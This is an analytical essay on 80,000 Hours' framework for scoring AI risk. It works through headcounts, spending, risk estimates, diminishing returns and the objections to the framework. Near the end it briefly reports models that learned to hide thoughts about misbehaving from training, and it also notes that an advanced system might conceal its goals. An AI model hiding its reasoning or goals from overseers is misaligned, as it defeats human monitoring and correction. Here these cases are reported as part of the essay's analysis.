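80,000 Hours often compares safety spending with spending on making AI more capable. In 2017 Wiblin put capabilities spending at over 100 times safety spending, which implies at least $900 million for capabilities. For the 2022 profile, Hilton guessed that DeepMind's 2020 expenses of about £1 billion were a tenth of the world total, which would make the total about £10 billion. He used the entire AI sector's 2021 revenue, about $340 billion, as an upper bound.

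Hilton then wrote that even $1 billion, his lowest estimate, would be about 100 times the spending on safety, but it is 20 times his own figure of $50 million. He may have carried the ratio over from the 2017 scorecard, whose figure of $10 million would give 100. The error matters less for his middle estimate of £10 billion, since that was roughly $13 billion, or about 260 times $50 million.

For 2026, 80,000 Hours compares hundreds of billions of dollars a year invested in more powerful AI with at most $1 billion for alignment and control, a ratio of at least several hundred to one. But much of the investment buys chips and data centres, while safety research consists largely of people's time. The gap in people is far smaller. 80,000 Hours thinks there are probably under 10,000 researchers working on frontier AI, so they outnumber the 1,000 people in alignment and control by at most ten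 to one, or at most about 17 to one if only McAleese's technical staff count.

The gap may be widening. One of McAleese's readers estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30–40% a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21% for technical safety staff, and noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000.

Spending on AI capabilities doesn't enter the neglectedness score, so a field of 1,100 people scores 5.9 whether AI companies spend $1 billion or $1 trillion. That spending could still affect the scores for scale and solvability. If it brings dangerous systems sooner, it may raise the risk and leave less time for safety research to succeed.

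### The comparison with biosecurity

Whether AI or biosecurity is more neglected depends on whether one counts people or dollars. By one estimate, about 160 people work full-time on existential biological risk, a seventh of McAleese's count for AI, so biosecurity would score 7.6 for neglectedness and AI 5.9. AI scores higher on spending, with 4 points to biosecurity's 2, because 80,000 Hours estimates that up to $10 billion a year goes to catastrophic pandemics, ten times its figure for AI.

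The definitions explain most of the contradiction, since much of the biosecurity money goes to things like vaccines for known diseases. 80,000 Hours thinks probably less than $100 million goes to the most effective work on worst-case pandemics. That amount would score at least 6, much closer to the score from the headcount. A fair comparison with AI would need equally strict definitions for both fields, and the $10 billion is based on a very broad definition while the 160 people are based on a very narrow one.

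### The 2017 score with later headcounts

The table below is this report's own calculation, not a score published by 80,000 Hours. It keeps the 2017 scores of 15 for scale and 4 for solvability and changes only the number of people.

| People | Basis | Neglectedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2017 | 8.0 | 27.0 |
| 300 | August 2022 | 7.0 | 26.0 |
| 1,100 | 2025 | 5.9 | 24.9 |
| 3,000 | "A few thousand", 2026 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
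| 10,000 | Ceiling, 2026 | 4.0 | 23.0 |

Using the later headcounts lowers the total score by 2 to 4 points. Only about 2 of those points come from growth in the field, from 100 people to 1,100 under roughly similar definitions. The rest come from counting more kinds of work. With 1,100 people in the field, one more person would cut the risk by about 1 in 3.5 million, compared with 1 in 300,000 in 2017.

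The broadest counts also require a scale score that covers more risks. The 10,000 people work on many risks from AI, including its misuse to gain power, so counting them all towards the risk from power-seeking systems alone would make that problem look less neglected than it is. Spending of $1 billion also scores 4, and the neglectedness score is the lowest of the column scores, so the total would be 23 even with only 1,100 people.

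Some parts of the field are still as neglected as the whole field was in 2017. 80,000 Hours thinks only tens of people focus directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. A problem with fifty people working on it would score 8.6 for neglectedness, slightly more than AI risk received in the original scorecard.

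## Do the objections to the framework undermine AI's place at the top?

Most of the objections reduce AI's lead but do not eliminate it. The exception is the claim that safety work may do more harm than good, because the scores cannot represent a negative effect.

AI scores 24 if it carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, $1 billion a year is spent on reducing that risk, and doubling the effort would remove 1% of it. Nuclear weapons, with the same spending and solvability but a 0.01% risk, score 18, so the six-point gap comes entirely from the risk estimates.

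### Estimates of the risk differ by a factor of millions

The expert estimates that Hilton set beside his own 10% in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, from 0.5% to over 50%, span at least four points, as large a gap as 80,000 Hours wants before it trusts a ranking. The reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which informed much of 80,000 Hours' current profile, disagreed far more. Their estimates ran from 0.00002% to over 77%, a spread of 13 points. 80,000 Hours lists these figures and the others below. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good forecasting record.)

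| Who made the estimate | Risk from AI | Period | Scale score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of Carlsmith's reviewers | 0.00002% | to 2070 | 4.6 |
| Superforecasters, before discussion | 0.3% | to 2070 | 13.0 |
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | 0.38% | to 2100 | 13.2 |
| Superforecasters, after discussion | 1% | to 2070 | 14.0 |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% | to 2100 | 15.0 |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 survey | 5% | – | 15.4 |
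| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% | to 2070 | 15.4 |
| Highest of Carlsmith's reviewers | over 77% | to 2070 | over 17.7 |

The scale table stops at 16, so the last score comes from extending the table's formula. The estimates are also for different outcomes. The survey of AI researchers covered any "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as an example.

If the chance of AI killing everyone is 0.38%, as the tournament's superforecasters estimated, AI would score 21.2. That is only 3.2 points more than nuclear weapons, a gap 80,000 Hours would consider close. But this comparison uses one group's estimate for AI and another group's for nuclear war. Forecasters who doubt that AI will kill everyone may also doubt that nuclear war will, in which case both scores would fall.

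Disagreement doesn't in itself lower AI's score, because 80,000 Hours works with expected values. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the reviewer with the lowest estimate is right and gives the other 10% to Hilton's estimate. Their expected risk is still about 1%, which gives a scale score of 14. They would have to be 99.9% sure of the lowest estimate for AI's scale score to fall to that of nuclear weapons. But the same reasoning works for any danger to which somebody credible assigns a large probability, which is one reason to distrust very high scores.

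The other two scores are uncertain as well. Suppose each score is typically off by one point, a factor of about three, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The gap between two problems' totals combines six such errors, so it is typically off by √6, or about 2.4 points. With a four-point gap, the ranking would then be wrong about one time in twenty, or about one time in five if the typical error is two points.

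80,000 Hours advised readers to take the totals with "a lot of salt". Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation Frameworks*, replied that with enough salt there is no point in ranking. 80,000 Hours answers that it never relies on the scores alone, and that writing the numbers down reveals large differences people might otherwise miss and lets others criticise the reasoning. This is a fair defence for a six-point gap, but it is much weaker for the two-point gap between AI and the most favourable reconstruction of factory farming's score.

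### How much depends on future generations?

AI's 2017 scale score of 15 corresponds to a 3.2% risk. If we count only the years of life that people would lose in the catastrophe itself, that risk comes to

3.2% × 8 billion people × 40 years ÷ 100 years ≈ 100 million QALYs a year

which scores 12. The calculation assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone, that it is equally likely in every year of the century, and that whenever it comes there are 8 billion people with an average of 40 healthy years left. Some of those people have not been born yet. If only people alive today count, they have fewer years to lose as they age. With remaining lifespans spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, the average loss over the century is about 11 years, and the score drops to 10.9.

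Every extinction risk loses three points in the first version of this calculation, so AI would keep its lead if only extinction mattered. But disasters that leave survivors now count for much more. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a nuclear war that kills a billion people with 40 years left each. The expected loss from that alone is 40 million QALYs a year, which gives a scale score of 11.2. AI's lead in scale over nuclear weapons would shrink from five points to less than one.

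The comparison with global health changes too. On the 2017 figures, without future generations, one extra person working on AI risk throughout the century would save about 10,000 QALYs a year. At $100,000 per worker, that is $10 per QALY. With today's 1,100 people in the field, it is about $110. GiveWell once estimated that malaria nets save a child's life for about $7,500, or $125 per year of a 60-year life. So for someone who gives no weight to the long-term future, AI safety and malaria nets are roughly equally cost-effective, and the AI figure depends on a guess that doubling the field would remove 1% of the risk.

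80,000 Hours tells readers with other values to use their own definition of scale. It also thinks that so few people work on behalf of future generations partly because society disregards them. It argues that if you care about something ten times as much as the average person does, you should expect working on it to have about ten times the impact, judged by your own values.

Some people doubt that the future is worth saving. Jamie Harris, commenting on *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, reported that British 16- to 18-year-olds very commonly disputed that the future was on track to be good after hearing a talk by MacAskill. If the future's expected value were zero, AI would keep roughly the 12 points that come from the present. If it were negative, preventing extinction could make things worse, and the scale table has no row for that case.

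### Does each extra dollar do less?

The neglectedness score rests on diminishing returns, and on a particular kind. Let S be the share of a problem that a field solves with resources R. If returns are logarithmic,

S(R) = a·ln R + c

where a and c are constants. Doubling the resources adds a·ln 2R − a·ln R = a·ln 2. R has dropped out, so every doubling solves the same share, whether the field goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. One more dollar adds dS/dR = a/R, so in a field with ten times the money it achieves a tenth as much. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, an EA Forum post, gets the same result by differentiating total impact, which it writes as the product of importance, tractability and the logarithm of resources.

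Cotton-Barratt explains why real fields might behave this way. A field may contain many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously and is unrelated to their value. If as many problems cost around $10 million as cost around $1 million, solving the harder batch costs ten times as much and does the same amount of good. The pattern is only approximate. In one of his spreadsheet models, people work simultaneously on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Doubling the field's resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units divides the value of the next unit by 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems, the same doubling divides that value by 1.9.

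He expects the approximation to fail near the beginning or end of a field, and where one discovery matters far more than the others. AI safety is young and might depend on a single breakthrough. For that case, he recommends treating the field as one problem of unknown difficulty. Expected returns on such a problem are still often roughly logarithmic, because nobody knows how far off the solution is.

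Some problems have a known funding threshold, below which neglect makes the next dollar less useful. When Covid appeared, going from $1 million to $2 million would have brought the world no closer to vaccinating billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations, but accepts that they might also occur in very small fields. AI safety may have been one of these fields. Hilton named a shortage of mentors as one reason why the field still had only 300 people in 2022. With almost no senior researchers to train newcomers, an early recruit who went on to train others could have been more valuable than a later one.

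*Against neglectedness* proposes measuring the rate of diminishing returns, D, from a project's history. After R units of resources, the next unit contributes in proportion to (R + 1)^D − R^D. If D is 0.5, the field's growth from 100 people to 1,100 since 2017 divides the next person's contribution by 3.3 and lowers AI's total score by one point. Logarithmic returns would divide the contribution by 11 and lower the score by two points. It isn't known which is closer for AI, because nobody has measured what share of the problem the field had solved when it had 100 people or when it had 1,100.

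The logarithmic model also makes very low solvability scores hard to believe. At AI's score of 4, each doubling of effort solves 1% of the problem, so a thousandfold increase (about ten doublings) would solve about 10%. At a score of 2, the same increase would solve only 1%. So low a figure is plausible if a solution is impossible or nobody knows where to start, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think progress on AI risk is virtually impossible without stopping AI development. A score of 2 would lower AI's total to 22.

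Hilton's profile partly supported the pessimists by stating that nobody yet knew which AI policies would be useful. A forum user called weeatquince, who worked on policy, disagreed. The US government was already drafting guidance for AI companies, and weeatquince was pushing for the guidance to recommend that developers isolate and test any dangerous system that could improve itself.

Even if AI stays first, diminishing returns are a reason not to have everyone work on it. Under logarithmic returns, a community does the most good when it divides its resources in proportion to scale times solvability. If AI carries a 10% risk and pandemics 1%, and the two are equally solvable, the best split is ten to one in AI's favor. 80,000 Hours reported that many of its advisers would ideally put 5–20% of the effective altruism community's resources into issues it had historically been less involved in,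 such as conflict between great powers and the governance of outer space.

### Is AI risk still neglected?

80,000 Hours argues that AI risk is neglected because few people work on it. But neglect only favors working on a problem if others avoid it for bad reasons, and companies have a commercial reason to make AI safe. For example, nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that tried to disempower its owner. 80,000 Hours replies that an advanced system might hide its goals well enough to pass for a good product, and that competition could push a company to release it.

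If the commercial argument were right, AI would lose points on solvability, not neglectedness. If companies were going to solve most of the problem anyway, so that doubling the deliberate effort removed only 0.1% of the risk, AI would lose two points.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers contains evidence for both sides. Seventy percent of respondents wanted the field to give safety research more priority, which suggests that it was still neglected. Most also considered alignment harder than other problems in AI, which is a reason to score solvability lower.

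### Where does one problem end and another begin?

Dividing a problem into ten equal parts gives each part the same total score as the whole. Each has a tenth of the risk, which lowers its scale score by two points, and a tenth of the staff, which raises its neglectedness score by two points. An unequal division can change the total. A part with half the risk and a tenth of the staff loses 0.6 points for scale and gains 2 for neglectedness, so it scores 1.4 points more than the whole. The remainder, with half the risk and nine tenths of the staff, scores 0.5 points less than the whole.

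80,000 Hours did something like this when it listed AI-enabled power grabs separately from AI systems that seek power. If 50 people work on power grabs and 1,100 on power-seeking systems, and both problems are equally solvable, power grabs score higher when their risk is more than 1/22 of the risk from power-seeking systems. If power-seeking systems pose a 10% risk, the threshold is about 0.45%. The higher score is useful information if the two groups' work is separate. But if much of the research on power-seeking systems also makes power grabs harder, power grabs are less neglected than they look and should get a lower solvability score.

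Changing which spending counts can also remove AI's lead. If only the roughly $100 million spent on the most effective work on worst-case pandemics is counted, the highest total score for pandemics rises from 22 to 24. That equals AI's score with $1 billion in spending, unless AI's spending is also counted more narrowly.

An extreme example is the problem of helping one particular poor person who receives no aid. Nobody is working on it, so it looks perfectly neglected, yet helping that person does no more good than helping their equally poor neighbour. A consistent scorer would also rate the problem's scale as tiny. 80,000 Hours accepts that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it, and its only protection against this is to compare problems of similar breadth.

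### People choose projects, not problems

Dickens objects that scale, neglectedness and tractability describe problems, while donors mostly pay for particular solutions. He argues that once you know enough about a project to estimate its effect directly, you should do that instead. Before giving to the charity Raising for Effective Giving, he estimated how much good it had done, how strong the evidence was, and whether new money would achieve as much as earlier money. Plant, in *Doing good badly*, goes further and argues that nobody can evaluate a whole problem, only the solutions they have thought of. People who think they can evaluate the whole problem may dismiss it before looking for good solutions.

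Nuclear weapons could be such a case. Suppose $1 million a year goes to developing ways to produce food without sunlight after a nuclear war, and that this work could address a tenth of the extinction risk. It would score 8 on scale and 10 on neglectedness. With a solvability score of 4, the total would be 22, four points more than for nuclear weapons as a whole and within two points of AI. The figures are invented, but they show how a neglected solution to a crowded problem can compete with the average project on AI.

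A respondent from 80,000 Hours agreed with Dickens about projects with a track record. For new fields and start-ups, the respondent thought it better to judge the problem and the team. An organisation can switch to a better solution within the same field, and funders who stay in one field build up knowledge that helps them choose. Both points apply even more strongly to careers. Someone who joins AI safety today will probably work on several projects, some of which nobody has thought of yet, so the quality of the field matters more to them than to a donor making a single grant.

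### Could safety work make things worse?

The solvability table has no score for cases where doubling the effort achieves nothing or raises the risk. Commenting on *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the forum user Sjlver argued that the possibility of raising the risk deserves attention. Research on interpretability and robustness makes AI systems easier to trust, so companies may deploy more of them sooner. Forecasts of powerful AI can attract investment. Since nobody can run a controlled trial on preventing a catastrophe, researchers may not find out that they are doing harm.

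Suppose there is a 60% chance that doubling the field would cut the risk by 3%, and a 40% chance that it would raise the risk by 2%. On average the risk falls by 1%, which gives AI its usual solvability score of 4. If the possible increase is 4% instead of 2%, the average reduction is only 0.2% and the score drops to 2.6. At 4.5% the expected benefit is zero. Above that, adding people would raise the risk on average, so the problem's scale and neglectedness would not be reasons to join the field.

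At least one safety method has already backfired. OpenAI researchers trained models not to think about misbehaving, and according to 80,000 Hours, some models learned to hide such thoughts and kept misbehaving. But the researchers caught the problem, and developers can now avoid the method.

Koehler replied to Sjlver that people who try to reduce a risk will sometimes increase it by mistake but should reduce it on average. She accepted that the problem is less tractable because it is hard to know what works, but she did not think this decisive. Hilton added that when he tried to imagine a world without any safety research, it did not seem safer. Both replies are judgements about the field as a whole, and neither shows that any particular line of research helps. Sjlver partly agreed, since safety research does little to speed up AI if companies are racing ahead anyway. But companies have their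 own reasons to fund interpretability and robustness, so Sjlver suggested that 80,000 Hours direct people towards work that is more central to safety.
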